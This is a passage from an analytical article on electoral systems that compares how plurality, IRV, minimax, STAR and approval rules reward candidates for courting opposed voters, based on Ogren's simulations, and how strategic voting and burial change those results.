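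Suppose there are four groups, and a small change of opinion in each alters the candidate's result in 0, 10, 40 and 30 of every 1,000 elections. Dividing by the average, 20, gives values of 0, 0.5, 2 and 1.5.

Dividing by the average removes any difference between rules in how often elections are close. If opposed voters score 0.6 under one rule and 0.3 under another, they make up twice as large a share of the candidate's opportunities under the first, but they don't necessarily decide twice as many elections. This is the right comparison for a candidate deciding how to spend a fixed amount of time, but it can't show whether one rule makes candidates try harder overall.

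### The simulated elections

Ogren's main results come from 250,000 simulated electorates, each with five candidates and 72 voters in 24 groups of three. That gives 120 combinations of candidate and group to test in each electorate. (The choice of five candidates owes something to Final Five Voting, an American proposal for general elections with five finalists.)

The change in opinion is small, about 11 percent of a standard deviation of a voter's utilities. On average it moves the candidate up 0.17 places on a ranked ballot or adds 0.22 stars to a STAR score, and produces an extra approval about 5 percent of the time. Most of the affected voters therefore fill in the same ballot as before, and only the few who were already close to changing their ballots do so.

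The electorates come from a clustered spatial model that Wolk and colleagues built for their study of STAR. It has three stages:

1. The model creates political issues and gives them weights by breaking an imaginary stick. One issue takes a random share of the stick, the next takes a random share of what remains, and so on until the remainder is negligible. A few issues therefore matter a lot and the rest matter little.
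2. It sorts the issues into bundles, and within each bundle it divides the voters into camps. Voters arrive one at a time, and each either joins an existing camp, with larger camps more likely to attract them, or starts a new one. In the standard setting the tenth voter has a one-in-ten chance of starting a camp. Two people can be in the same camp on one bundle of issues and in different camps on another.
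3. Each camp has its own average position and its own spread on each issue, and its members' positions follow a bell curve around that average.

Wolk and colleagues chose this model over two simpler ones because of how often each produces cycles. Making each voter's preferences random and unrelated to anyone else's produces far more cycles than real elections have, while drawing all voters from a single bell curve produces too few. With clusters, cycles occur in just under 2 percent of Ogren's elections. Wolk and colleagues believe this kind of model is realistic, but they did not fit it to data from any country.

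Before ordering the voters by their support for a candidate, the simulation rescales each voter's utilities to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A voter's position therefore depends on their opinion of that candidate relative to the others. Someone who dislikes all five candidates, but dislikes this one least, is placed among the supporters.

Finally, voters need a way to turn their opinions into ballots. The main results assume that voters are sincere, meaning that they ignore polls. Each voter has only one sincere ranking. For STAR, voters give their favourite five stars and scale the other scores to match. For approval ballots, voters need a threshold for approving a candidate, and Ogren looked for one where no voter could gain by using a different threshold if everybody else used it. On a scale where the average candidate is at 0 and the voter's favourite is at 1, this threshold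 was about 0.5 for approval voting and 0.35 for approval top-two. The simulations use 0.4 for both. Few people would do this arithmetic in a polling booth, but deriving the threshold leaves less room to pick one that benefits a favoured voting method.

### Where each curve peaks

The rules differ most in how they treat the voters at the far left of the graph. The table shows the values for five candidates and sincere voters.

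| Rule | Incentive to please the most opposed voters | How many of them are worth one average voter |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | almost 0 | no realistic number |
| Plurality top-two | about 1/3 | about 3 |
| IRV | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| Minimax | 0.64 | 1.6 |

Plurality has the highest peak of any rule, well towards the supportive end of the line. If 30 percent of the vote is enough to win, the voters who matter are those wavering over whether this candidate is their favourite, and they stand roughly 70 percent of the way along the line. Voters at the unsupportive end will never make the candidate their favourite, so the candidate loses nothing by alienating them.

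Plurality top-two moves the peak slightly further towards the base, because a candidate can reach the runoff by finishing second, which takes fewer votes than finishing first. But the runoff also lets opposed voters choose between two candidates they dislike, which is why their value is about one third.

IRV's curve is almost the same as the two-round system's. It is slightly higher for voters between 30 and 60 percent of the way along, and its peak is correspondingly lower. The difference disappears at the opposed end, because those voters' ballots seldom reach the candidate before the final round. On average, pleasing a voter in the friendlier half of the electorate is worth nearly three times as much as pleasing one in the less friendly half. In this model, a candidate has about as much reason to court committed opponents under an ordinary two-round system as under IRV. But the model assumes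 that everyone votes in both rounds, which makes the two-round system look better than it otherwise would.

Minimax has a much lower peak, in the middle of the line. Cycles are so rare in these electorates that every other Condorcet method would have nearly the same curve.

Approval voting also peaks in the middle, but more sharply, because a ballot can only approve a candidate or not, and voters with a middling opinion are the most likely to switch. In an earlier version of the study, Ogren pointed out a dip about three-quarters of the way along the curve, followed by a slight rise. The rise reflects the small gain from making firm supporters less willing to approve a strong rival.

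Adding a runoff gives more weight to voters who oppose a candidate, especially because the finalists tend to be alike. STAR's curve is flatter than approval top-two's because its ballot has six levels of support instead of two. STAR's curve is very close to minimax's.

### Why even minimax favours some voters

Under minimax, each change of preference counts equally, as in the earlier example where B gained equally from persuading either of two voters to prefer B to A. But the same small improvement in opinion changes preferences more often in some groups than in others, so the curve for minimax still shows some groups mattering more.

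The improvement matters only for voters who are nearly undecided between the Condorcet winner and the runner-up. Both candidates usually stand fairly near the centre, and these voters are often fairly near both. They are therefore more likely to have a slightly favourable opinion of the two than to loathe them. Minimax's curve in effect shows where these voters stand, and it would be flat only if they were spread evenly along the line.

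STAR is slightly flatter than minimax, and Ogren thinks the most likely reason is that STAR voters can give two finalists the same score. Under minimax, a voter who moves from preferring A to preferring B changes B's margin by two votes at a single point. Under STAR, the same voter may first score the two equally, which changes the margin by one vote, and later score B higher, which changes it by one more. Two smaller steps at different levels of opinion produce a lower and wider peak than one large step. The simulated minimax voters never rank candidates equally, although some advocates of the method would allow it. If equal rankings were allowed, the difference might disappear.

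Another problem with scores and approvals is that the position of the peak depends on how generously voters give them. If everyone supported only their favourite, STAR and approval voting would have the same curve as plurality. If everyone gave full support to all but their least favourite, the peak would move far to the left.

Ogren argues that sensible voters would bring the peak near the middle even without any polls. If the peak were well to the right, voters who tend to support any given candidate would have more influence than those who don't. People could then gain influence by supporting more candidates, which would move the peak left. If the peak were too far to the left, they could gain influence by supporting fewer. The simulated STAR voters produce a central peak without any tuning, but it would be somewhat further to the left if they always gave their last choice zero, as the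 STAR campaign's instructions say. STAR's advantage over IRV therefore doesn't depend on the exact scoring formula, but it does assume that voters have learned to use the scale sensibly.

### Three candidates and ten

To compare whole curves instead of their left-hand ends, Ogren uses the earth mover's distance from an even curve. Think of the area under the graph as a heap of earth. The distance is the least work needed to level it, where work means the amount of earth moved multiplied by how far it travels. With the total amount of earth and the length of the graph both set to 1, this comes to

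*EMU* = (1/*K*²) × Σⱼ | Σₖ≤ⱼ (*CI*(*k*) − 1) |,

where the inner sum runs over groups 1 to *j* and the outer sum over every *j* from 1 to *K*. In the four-group example, the inner sums are −1, −1.5, −0.5 and 0. Their sizes add up to 3, so the distance is 3/16, or about 0.19.

A perfectly even curve scores 0, and a voting rule under which only the single most supportive group mattered would score close to 0.5. A rule that ignored the less supportive half of the electorate and treated everyone in the other half equally would score 0.25. If it ignored the quarter at each end instead, it would score only 0.125, because the weight would not have to move as far to make the curve even. The measure is designed to penalise ignoring the less supportive half more than ignoring both ends.

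| Rule | Three candidates | Ten candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | .178 | .287 |
| IRV | .114 | .172 |
| STAR | .080 | .028 |

With ten candidates, plurality is more lopsided than a rule that ignored half the voters, and IRV is about as lopsided as plurality with three candidates.

The number of candidates also affects which change of voting method evens out the incentives more. With three candidates, moving from plurality to IRV evens them out by .064, and moving from IRV to STAR adds only .034. With ten, the first move evens them out by .115 and the second adds .144. People who disagree about whether IRV's incentives are closer to those of plurality or STAR may therefore have different numbers of candidates in mind.

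The gap widens because the curves move in opposite directions. When first choices decide who survives, each extra candidate reduces the share that a contender needs, so the wavering voters who matter most are closer to the supportive end. IRV also has more rounds in which a candidate can be eliminated for having too few first choices. With three candidates there is only one such round, and IRV and plurality top-two are the same rule if nobody changes their mind or stays at home. Their shared curve then has two peaks, one among the voters who could get the candidate into the final and another in the middle, among those who could help the candidate win it. With ten candidates, the central peak has faded, and the curve for plurality top-two is almost as sharply peaked as the one for plurality.

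Under minimax and STAR, the voters who matter most are those nearly undecided between a candidate and the strongest rival. In a three-way race, that rival is one of only two other candidates, so a voter's opinion of the candidate relative to the field is a good guide to whether the voter prefers the candidate to the rival. If the race between them is close, the voters split about evenly, and the undecided ones gather near the middle of the line. In a ten-way race, the rival is one of nine others, and a voter may be undecided between the two while ranking them first and second, fifth and sixth, or ninth and tenth. The undecided voters are therefore more scattered, and the curve is flatter. The curve also flattens under approval top-two as the field grows. Under approval voting without a runoff, it becomes less flat as the field grows, although with three candidates it is flatter than under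 approval top-two.

Two plans that reformers are proposing, Foley and Maskin's and Ohio's consensus bill, have three finalists, and changing the voting rule affects candidates' incentives least in a field that small. On the other hand, the ten-candidate result probably makes IRV look better than it should, because the simulated voters rank all ten candidates. Many real IRV elections limit how many candidates a voter may rank, and a ballot can't help anyone in the final round if all the candidates it ranks have been eliminated.

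### Elections with several winners

The same method works when a district elects more than one person, as under the proportional representation that Lijphart recommends for divided societies. Ogren tested several multi-winner rules with 20 candidates and four seats, again five candidates per seat.

The best-known of them is the single transferable vote, which uses ranked ballots like IRV's. With four seats, a candidate needs just over a fifth of the vote to be sure of winning one, and so has little reason to court anyone else. The curve is more lopsided than that of any single-winner rule with five candidates. The incentive to please the most opposed voters is 0.03, and a voter near the supportive end is worth about 23 times as much as one in the middle.

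Much of this follows from proportionality itself, but the elimination rule matters too. When Ogren eliminated the candidate with the weakest head-to-head record instead of the one with the fewest votes, the incentive to court the most opposed voters rose to 0.38, and the curve became somewhat more even than IRV's. A proportional method can therefore give candidates some reason to court opponents, at least in simulation.

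### Other electorates and other ways of lining up voters

Ogren repeated the five-candidate simulations with several other kinds of electorate. In the most artificial one, every voter's opinions are random and unrelated to anyone else's. Plurality still has the most lopsided incentives, followed by plurality top-two, and candidates under IRV still gain much more from supporters than from opponents. Minimax and STAR are still the most even. The two approval rules do worse than before, with peaks as sharp as plurality's and well to the right. Ogren traces the sharpness to the line-up of voters, which separates them more cleanly when their opinions of different candidates are unrelated. The peaks are off-centre because the approval threshold no longer suits the electorate. In a realistic electorate, your liking a candidate is weak evidence that others do too, so your favourite has a better chance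 of winning than your least favourite, and you can be choosier about whom you approve. When opinions are unrelated this is no longer true, and voters would do better to approve every candidate they consider above average.

Placing voters and candidates on a single left-right scale makes a bigger difference to IRV. Under both IRV and plurality top-two, the incentive to court the most opposed quarter of voters falls from around 0.3 in the clustered model to well below 0.1. The final round usually has one candidate on each side of the centre, and neither has much hope of winning over voters on the far side of the other candidate.

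Committed opponents become persuadable when the two serious contenders are close together. Suppose voters and candidates are placed on a scale from 0 to 1, and a voter's utility for a candidate falls by the distance between them. If the contenders stand at 0.3 and 0.7, a voter at 0.9 prefers the second by 0.4, as does everyone else to the right of 0.7. Raising every voter's utility for the first contender by 0.05 would win over only the voters between 0.5 and 0.525. But if the contenders stand at 0.48 and 0.52, the voter at 0.9 prefers the second by just 0.04, so the same increase wins that vote and every other vote on the right. On a single scale, the leading contenders under a Condorcet method are those nearest the median, so they are often close together, whereas IRV can eliminate one of them early.

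With two or three issues of equal weight, the curves return to much the same shape as in the clustered model, so 0.31 is a fair summary for IRV if politics has several dimensions. In a country where nearly every question divides people along the same line, that value probably makes IRV look better than it is. Many of the places where reformers most want candidates to appeal to voters on the other side are divided in this way.

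The number of voters hardly matters. Using 720 instead of 72 gives a nearly identical graph.

How the voters are lined up matters more. There is no single correct way to decide which of two voters is more opposed to a candidate, and Ogren tried two alternatives to the method in the main results. One subtracts each voter's average utility but doesn't adjust for how strongly the voter feels about politics in general. With this method, the voting rules differ much less, and only plurality keeps a fairly sharp peak on the supportive side. This is probably because voters with mild feelings about every candidate now gather in the middle of the line. A small improvement in a candidate's appeal is large compared with the gaps between these voters' preferences, so they are the easiest to sway, and the middle groups matter more under every rule. The left-hand edge of the graph barely changes.

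The other alternative compares the candidate with the best of the voter's other options. This makes the peaks of plurality, plurality top-two and IRV much higher and the remaining curves flatter. Ogren distrusts it for rules that don't depend on first choices. A voter who strongly prefers a candidate with no chance of winning would appear strongly opposed to all the serious candidates, so the groups would separate their supporters from their opponents less clearly. That makes any curve look more even, just as ordering voters at random would make every rule appear perfectly fair.

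That is a good reason to avoid a noisy line-up, but it doesn't show that the line-up with the clearest separation between the rules is the most accurate. The conclusion about strong opponents is the safest, because it holds with or without an adjustment for the strength of voters' feelings. How much IRV overvalues supporters compared with minimax or STAR depends more on a choice that reasonable people could make differently.

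### What the measure leaves out

CID covers only direct appeals to voters, so it leaves out how donors and volunteers pull candidates towards their base. Ogren acknowledges that this pull may differ between voting rules, because money may buy more useful support under some rules than others.

The simulation also leaves out parties, and this omission may be unfair to IRV. Australian parties hand out cards that suggest how to rank the candidates. The simulation roughly captures a party that recommends whoever is closest to it, since that party behaves like a voter. But two parties can also agree to recommend each other second, perhaps in return for a concession on policy. CID doesn't account for that kind of exchange, which Horowitz and Reilly regard as the main benefit of preferential voting.

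Everyone in the simulations also votes. Buisseret and Prato's argument that IRV can give candidates more reason to court their base depends on supporters who stay at home unless a candidate excites them, so CID can't test it. Letting voters abstain would presumably make the base more valuable under every rule, as with donors, but perhaps not equally.

The simulation also fails to update the polls when a group's opinion of a candidate changes. This doesn't affect sincere voters, who ignore polls, but it does affect voters who consider who can win. A candidate who rises in the polls attracts more strategic votes, especially under plurality, and supporters are the easiest people to gain a few points from.

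Each curve also averages over all the candidates. Those with no chance of winning contribute almost nothing, since a small change never alters their result, so the average mostly reflects the serious contenders. Minimax's contenders tend to be more central than plurality's, and the voters who like a central candidate least are closer to that candidate than an extreme candidate's least favorable voters are to theirs. Part of the gap between 0.31 and 0.64 may therefore come from the kind of candidate each rule keeps in contention, rather than from how it treats a given candidate's opponents. Ogren suggests fixing the camps in place and measuring the incentives of a candidate at each position, which would separate the two effects. This would also let researchers model a particular society, such as one with two hostile communities, for which an average over thousands of varied electorates may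 be a poor guide.

CID also doesn't measure how polite a campaign is. A Republican who makes a dubious accusation of corruption against another Republican may damage the tone of a primary without dividing the parties further. The same accusation against a Democrat is more likely to divide them, because it angers voters who are already opposed to the accuser. CID reflects how much a candidate loses by angering those voters, but it is of little use for assessing attacks within a candidate's own camp.

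### Two versions by one author

Ogren's first version, from June 2023, used 100,000 simulated electorates for the main comparison and gave the most opposed voters a value of .27 under IRV and .60 under minimax. The second version, from April 2024, gives .31 and .64. In both, these voters are worth a little over twice as much under minimax as under IRV. The earth mover's distances differ by no more than .003 between the versions.

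Between the 2023 and 2024 versions, the abstract changed more than the numbers did. The 2023 abstract said that STAR, Condorcet methods and some others give candidates as much reason to appeal to currently opposed voters as to their base. The 2024 abstract said only that Condorcet methods and STAR "provide the most balanced incentives", and added that strategic voting reduces the differences between methods. The newer wording fits the evidence better, since even under minimax the most opposed voters matter about a third less than average. The 2024 conclusion still makes a slightly stronger claim than the abstract, describing the incentives to appeal to all voters as "comparable" under Condorcet methods, STAR and approval top-two.

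The second version also drops score voting, which had the most even curve in the first. Ogren had already warned that this result relied on voters giving honest middling scores when they would do better to exaggerate.

All of these results come from one researcher, Ogren, who co-wrote the academic case for STAR and has belonged to the group that campaigns for it. Before the study appeared, Ogren advised philanthropists in a 2022 essay, *[Cause Exploration Prizes] Voting Methods*, not to fund campaigns for IRV, partly because it "does significantly less for depolarization" than other alternatives to plurality. Ogren estimated that early support for STAR or a Condorcet method would return about 100,000 times its cost, largely because these methods would reduce polarisation more than approval voting would. The essay also mentioned that work on CID was already under way.

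The modelling choices don't all favour the same method. Forbidding tied rankings makes minimax look slightly worse beside STAR, but assuming that voters rank every candidate helps IRV. Ogren also reports results that weaken the case for the favoured rules, such as the line-up that shrinks the differences. The main result doesn't require much trust in the author, because anyone can see from the counting rules why IRV makes little use of an opponent's lower rankings. The sizes of the effects do depend on the model, and the best check would be for someone with no stake in the outcome to rebuild it. The code is public, in ragconsumer's *Voting Method Evaluation Suite* on GitHub, so a sceptic could start by changing the electorate or how voters fill in their ballots.

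## What changes when voters are strategic or support only one candidate

The incentives in the previous section, such as IRV's 0.31 and minimax's 0.64 for the most opposed voters, come from simulations in which people ignore the polls and vote sincerely. Many real voters abandon a favourite who seems to have no chance, or support one candidate and leave the rest of the ballot blank. Ogren reran the simulations with both kinds of voter.

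### Voters who follow the polls

A viability-aware voter uses polls to estimate each candidate's chance of winning. The voter then averages how much they like each candidate, weighted by those chances, and uses the result, the expected value of the election, as a benchmark.

| Rule | What a viability-aware voter does |
|---|---|
| Plurality, plurality top-two | Multiplies each candidate's advantage over the benchmark by their chance of winning, and votes for the highest |
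| Approval, approval top-two | Approves everyone at or above the benchmark |
| IRV | Puts the candidates at or above the benchmark first, ordered by quality times chance of winning, and ranks the rest sincerely |
| STAR | Pushes scores towards 0 and 5, but keeps a gap between candidates who may meet in the runoff |
| Minimax | Votes sincerely, because the strategy that Wolk and colleagues had tried for it didn't pay |

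Suppose a Blue supporter rates Blue 5, Purple 3 and Red 0, and thinks Red has a 60 percent chance of winning, Purple 35 and Blue 5. The benchmark is the winner's expected rating, 0.05 × 5 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.60 × 0 = 1.3. Blue's rating is 3.7 above that, and multiplying by Blue's 5 percent chance gives 0.19. Purple's is only 1.7 above, but multiplying by Purple's 35 percent chance gives 0.60. Under plurality, this voter therefore chooses Purple.

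If all 30 Blue supporters do the same, Purple beats Red by 55 to 45. Red could then win by persuading six of them that Red is the lesser evil. When they voted sincerely for Blue, their opinion of Red and Purple made no difference.

Strategic voting narrows the gaps between the rules because it turns the election into a contest between the leading candidates, in which even voters who dislike both have a say. Minimax and STAR already give these voters a say, so their influence has the most room to grow under plurality, plurality top-two and IRV. When Ogren made every voter viability-aware, opposed voters became far more valuable under those three rules. Plurality still had the sharpest peak and gave opposed voters the least weight, with plurality top-two and IRV between it and the other rules. The result fits Horowitz's argument that strategic voting can help moderates win under IRV.

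Ogren also varied the share of voters who were strategic. Where strategy improves a rule's results, nearly all the improvement comes from the first 60 percent of voters to vote strategically, except under plurality. The running example suggests why. Under IRV, only three of Blue's 30 supporters need to rank Purple first, because the other 27 ballots then transfer to Purple. Under plurality, votes for Blue never transfer, so Purple needs 21 of the 30.

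The improvement also depends on the kind of poll voters see. A poll of first choices would put Purple last with 25 percent, and Blue's supporters would have little reason to switch. The simulated plurality voters see a first-choice poll, but the simulated IRV voters see an approval poll, which Purple would lead with 55 percent using the scores from the STAR example. Real IRV voters might not have such helpful information.

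No one knows how many voters would vote strategically under these methods. Ogren cites estimates that about 35 percent of British voters and between 63 and 85 percent of Japanese voters are strategic, but found almost no research on IRV, approval or STAR voters outside the laboratory. Strategic voting may be more common under plurality and approval, where voters can more easily see how to do it.

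### Voters who support one candidate whatever they think of the rest

In the bullet-vote test, a randomly chosen 29 percent of voters support only their favourite, regardless of their opinion of the other candidates. The figure comes from FairVote, which found that 71 percent of voters rank more than one candidate in the median IRV election.

Bullet voting affects minimax and STAR most, moving their peaks well towards the supportive end, because a candidate gains nothing from a bullet voter without becoming that voter's favourite. If nine of Blue's 30 supporters rank nobody else, Purple's lead over Red shrinks from 55–45 to 46–45. Red gains nothing from those nine by softening its positions unless one of them ranks a second choice.

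Candidates' incentives change little under IRV and approval top-two when some voters support only one candidate (bullet voting). IRV already depends heavily on first choices. Under approval top-two, the simulated bullet voters still choose between the finalists in the runoff, whereas under minimax or STAR they have no say between two candidates they left blank. Once more than a quarter of the electorate bullet votes, approval top-two gives candidates the most even incentives of all the rules. That advantage would shrink if bullet voters skipped the runoff.

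Critics of STAR and approval voting expect more bullet votes under those rules than under IRV, so Ogren also compared IRV without bullet votes to minimax, STAR and approval top-two with them. Even if nearly half the voters under those three methods cast bullet votes regardless of their views, candidates' incentives would still be more even than under IRV.

In St. Louis's 2025 primary, two-thirds of ballots approved only one candidate. This figure measures something different from the simulated limit, so it is not necessarily worse. Some of those voters probably liked only one candidate, and the simulation counts such people as sincere.

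### Burying a rival

Condorcet methods are open to a different strategy called burial, in which voters insincerely rank a strong rival last. Suppose 26 of Red's 45 supporters prefer Purple to Blue but rank Blue second and Purple last.

| Contest | Sincere ballots | After 26 Red supporters bury Purple |
|---|---|---|
| Purple against Red | Purple by 10 | Purple by 10 |
| Purple against Blue | Purple by 40 | Blue by 12 |
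| Red against Blue | Red by 40 | Red by 40 |

There is now a cycle. Red's only defeat is by 10 votes, Purple's by 12 and Blue's by 40, so minimax elects Red. Plurality and IRV are immune to burial, because a ballot's lower rankings have no effect while its first choice is still in the race.

Burial gives Red a way to win without courting opponents. Instead of persuading six of Blue's supporters to prefer Red to Purple, Red can ask 26 loyal supporters to rank the candidate they like least above Purple. Persuading opponents still helps, because each Blue supporter who comes to prefer Red to Purple cuts Purple's lead over Red by two votes, and Red then needs one fewer supporter to bury Purple.

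Purple can still win if two of Blue's supporters rank Purple first, which cuts Blue's lead over Purple to 8. Being ranked second by these voters doesn't help Purple against Blue, so the threat of burial would give first choices some of the importance they have under IRV.

The plan can also backfire. If 16 of Purple's 25 supporters prefer Blue to Red, Red beats Blue by only 8, and the same 26 insincere ballots elect Blue, the worst result for the people who cast them.

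Burial can work under STAR too. With the scores from the STAR example, 26 Red supporters could give Purple no stars and Blue four. Blue would then beat Purple by 254 stars to 253, and Red would beat Blue in the runoff. The Equal Vote Coalition's *Strategic STAR Voting?* argues that this strategy doesn't help the voters who try it, because voters who doubt that their favourite can beat their second choice can't also be confident that their favourite will reach the runoff. But Red's supporters could be confident of reaching the runoff, because Red is far ahead on stars, and Red would lose there only to Purple.

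### A completion rule meant to stop burial

Maskin and Robinette (2024), in *Election Methods and Strategic Voting*, propose a way of settling cycles that is meant to make burial fail. It uses each candidate's diversity score, the number of different rankings that put that candidate first. They expect a moderate's supporters to disagree about which extreme is worse, while supporters of either extreme mostly agree that the other is worst.

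In the version Foley and Maskin describe, a ranking counts only if at least 5 percent of voters submit it. If there is no Condorcet winner, the candidate with the lowest diversity score drops out. If several candidates tie for lowest, the one with the fewest first choices drops out. This repeats until one of the remaining candidates beats all the others.

Foley and Maskin test the rule on the ballots from Alaska's 2022 special election, in which Begich was the Condorcet winner. Begich's supporters split into three groups large enough to matter, which ranked Palin second, Peltola second or nobody second. Palin's and Peltola's supporters each split into two such groups. If Peltola supporters making up 12 percent of all voters moved Palin above Begich, Palin would beat Begich, Begich would beat Peltola and Peltola would beat Palin. Minimax would then elect Peltola, because her three-point defeat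 would be the smallest of the three.

The plan fails under the diversity rule. The insincere ballots raise Peltola's score to three, equal to Begich's. Palin's score stays at two, so she is eliminated, and Begich beats Peltola by 46 percent to 43.

The rule doesn't protect Purple in the running electorate. All of Purple's supporters rank Red second, so Purple's diversity score is only one. After the burial Red has two, while Purple and Blue have one each. Purple has fewer first choices than Blue and drops out, and Red beats Blue by 70 to 30. Red doesn't even need 26 supporters to take part, because any cycle leads to the same result and 21 are enough to create one. The number needed under other completion rules varies:

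| Rule for settling the cycle | Red supporters who must bury Purple |
|---|---|
| Diversity score | 21 |
| Black's method | 21 |
| Minimax | 26 |
| Baldwin's method | 33 |

The failure is consistent with Maskin and Robinette's theorem, which assumes that at least some voters sincerely hold each ranking that fits a left-right scale. Here nobody ranks Purple first, Blue second and Red third. If five of Purple's supporters had that ranking, Purple's score would be two, Blue would drop out instead, and Purple would beat Red. Foley and Maskin report that preferences in 100 state and federal elections in Maine and Alaska were close enough to a left-right pattern for the rule to resist strategy.

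The rule may be less suitable for a society with two hostile communities. If Red and Purple belong to one community and Blue to the other, Purple's supporters may all rank Red second, as they do here. The rule would then give Purple a reason to win a few first-choice supporters who lean towards Blue's community, but winning them could be hard in the places that most need such appeals.

The theorem also assumes that all the strategic voters submit the same false ranking. Even if Purple has those five supporters, Red's side could still win if 16 of its voters ranked Red, Blue, Purple and another five ranked Blue, Red, Purple. All three candidates would then have a score of two, and Purple would drop out for having the fewest first choices. Maskin and Robinette think voters would struggle to coordinate like this, and a campaign seems unlikely to publicly ask some of its supporters to rank the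 candidate they most oppose first.

### How much a strategy gains on average

Voters considering a strategy need to know how likely it is to work, which a single example can't show. Wolk and colleagues, who include campaigners for STAR, measured this in simulated elections with six candidates. They took a group that might benefit from a strategy and changed its ballots one at a time, starting with the voter who had most to gain, until the winner changed. The score is how much better or worse the new winner was for the voter whose ballot changed the result, divided by how much that voter preferred their favourite to an average candidate. If the winner never changed, the score is zero.

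| Rule | Best strategy tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Abandon the favourite for a stronger candidate | 14% |
| Approval | Draw the line between the two leading candidates | 10% |
| IRV | Abandon the favourite for a stronger candidate | 3% |
| Approval top-two | Adjust which candidates to approve | 3% |
| STAR | Raise some scores without changing the order | 2% |
| Minimax | None | No gain |

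Burial is one of the strategies that, on average, hurt the voters who used them more than they helped under minimax and STAR. The 26 insincere ballots in the running example can either help or hurt the voters who cast them. They elect Red in one electorate and Blue in another that differs only in the second choices of Purple's supporters.

Drawing the approval line between the leaders helps opposed voters much as abandoning a favourite does under plurality. A Blue supporter approves whichever of Red and Purple is less bad, so changing that voter's mind moves an approval from one to the other. Exaggerating STAR scores makes less difference. Suppose every voter gives an acceptable compromise candidate four stars and a threatening rival one star. Purple then has 290 stars, Red 250 and Blue 150. Purple and Red still reach the runoff, and Red still has to win over some of Blue's supporters to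 beat Purple.

Wolk and colleagues also measured the quality of the winners with voter satisfaction efficiency:

VSE = (*W* − *A*) / (*B* − *A*),

where *W* is voters' average utility from the actual winner, *B* from the best possible winner and *A* from a candidate picked at random. This is the measure on which minimax and STAR came out highest. Viability-aware voting raised satisfaction under every rule where it paid, so strategic voters don't necessarily produce worse winners. The results stayed broadly similar when the simulations used other kinds of electorate, more or fewer candidates, or more accurate polls.

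Wolk and colleagues found that IRV voters did better by voting honestly than by following the general viability-aware strategy. The 3 percent gain came only from a narrower tactic, in which voters who preferred the third-placed candidate to the winner abandoned their favourite. Ogren's test with strategic voters used the general strategy for IRV, with a different poll, so many of the strategic IRV voters in that test may have followed advice that didn't help them.

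The Equal Vote Coalition says that STAR never encourages voters to score another candidate above their favourite. Wolk and colleagues find only that this strategy, on average, hurts voters more than it helps them. It can still help in a particular case, like that of the Blue supporter who could stop Red only by giving Purple more stars than Blue. The Coalition also cites earlier simulations by Quinn, in which strategy worked 18 times as often as it backfired under plurality, three times as often under IRV and about equally often under STAR.

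### How often a strategy could work

Research from outside the STAR campaign is more favorable to IRV. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) counted the simulated elections in which some group of voters could have voted insincerely to elect a candidate they all preferred to the one who wins under sincere voting. The table gives the results for five candidates, 99 voters and four political issues. "Compromising" means moving a candidate up the ballot to help them win, and "burying" means moving the candidate who wins under sincere voting down.

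| Rule | Any strategy | Compromising | Burying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 60% | 59% | 0% |
| Plurality top-two | 22% | 9% | 0% |
| IRV | 12% | 7% | 0% |
| Minimax | 41% | 1% | 29% |
| Approval | 78% | 15% | 74% |

Survey ratings of real American politicians from 1968 to 2008 give the same order for the five rules, with 13 percent for IRV and 51 percent for minimax. Under approval voting, burying usually just means withdrawing approval from a second favourite, so approval's high figure doesn't imply widespread dishonesty.

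Compromising almost never works under minimax because voters who prefer another candidate to the Condorcet winner already count for that candidate in the head-to-head contest, and ranking the candidate higher adds no votes there. Under IRV, no strategy can beat a Condorcet winner who has more than a third of first choices, because that candidate can't finish last while three candidates remain. Purple has only a quarter, which is why three of Blue's supporters can change the IRV result.

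The 41 percent for minimax is compatible with the finding that no strategy benefits voters under it, because the two studies measure different things. Green-Armytage tests whether a group that knew everyone else's ballot and acted together could succeed if nobody responded. Wolk and colleagues estimate what voters with imperfect information would gain on average, including the times when the strategy backfires. In more than nine in ten of the elections where minimax is vulnerable, the group can succeed simply by having all its members rank their candidate first and the sincere winner last. Minimax is protected because it is hard to know when to do this and to get enough people to join in.

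A voter acting alone has even less to gain. In *Condorcet Methods are Less Susceptible to Strategic Voting*, Wang, Cuff and Kulkarni studied three-candidate elections that a single ballot could decide, and calculated how often that voter would want to vote insincerely. Under plurality, it was between 13 and 20 percent of the time in the eight large electorates they analysed. Under Kemeny-Young, a Condorcet method that agrees with minimax when there are three candidates, it was zero in seven of the eight and about 20 percent in the other. Burial helps a voter only near a cycle, and their online survey about the 2012 presidential race found no cycles in any of the 165 three-way contests among 11 politicians. The 1,650 respondents came partly from web advertisements and paid online panels, so they weren't a representative sample.

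In the newest work, IRV again does better at resisting organised groups. Durand's *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (2025) uses a model in which each voter adopts one shared ranking with probability *θ* and otherwise picks a ranking at random. Each rule has a critical value of *θ*. In a large electorate, some group can almost always gain by voting strategically below that value and almost never above it. With *m* candidates, the critical value is (*m* − 2)/(3*m* − 2) for plurality and (*m* − 3)/(5*m* − 3) for plurality top-two, or 0.23 and 0.09 with five candidates. For IRV it is zero, so even a slight leaning towards the shared ranking protects the result.

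In *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, Durand (2026) extends the model to the other standard ranked rules. Minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's method have the same critical values, while Baldwin's method belongs to a second family and Black's to a third. The model's only adjustable setting is the number of candidates, yet it ranked most rules correctly on data from Netflix and FairVote. The model doesn't cover approval voting or STAR.

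However, the model's electorate is an easy case for IRV. The candidate at the top of the shared ranking wins every head-to-head contest and also has the most first choices, so a centre squeeze hardly ever arises. But in a polarised electorate like the running example, IRV gives Blue's supporters a good reason to abandon their favourite.

If IRV seldom rewards strategy elsewhere, most of its voters can safely be sincere, and the lower value of 0.31 for opposed voters better reflects its incentives. Plurality often rewards strategy, so its sincere value of almost zero is probably too low. Strategic voting is therefore likely to narrow the gap between plurality and IRV more than the gap between IRV and the alternatives. The estimate for minimax is also limited because Ogren's minimax voters never bury anyone. If campaigns learned to organise burial, candidates would have more reason to cultivate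 disciplined supporters, but the simulations don't measure how much more.

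## Where candidates stand and who wins

The CID holds every candidate's position fixed and shows which voters a candidate would benefit from courting a little more. Other researchers ask where candidates will choose to stand on a left-right scale, and how far the winner will be from the median voter. A voting rule can do well on one question and badly on the other. If Red softens just enough to become the lesser evil for Blue's supporters, Red has responded to opposed voters but may still be far from the centre. A rule may also elect a centrist who happened to run, without giving any other candidate a reason to change.

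### Why a crowded centre breaks up under plurality

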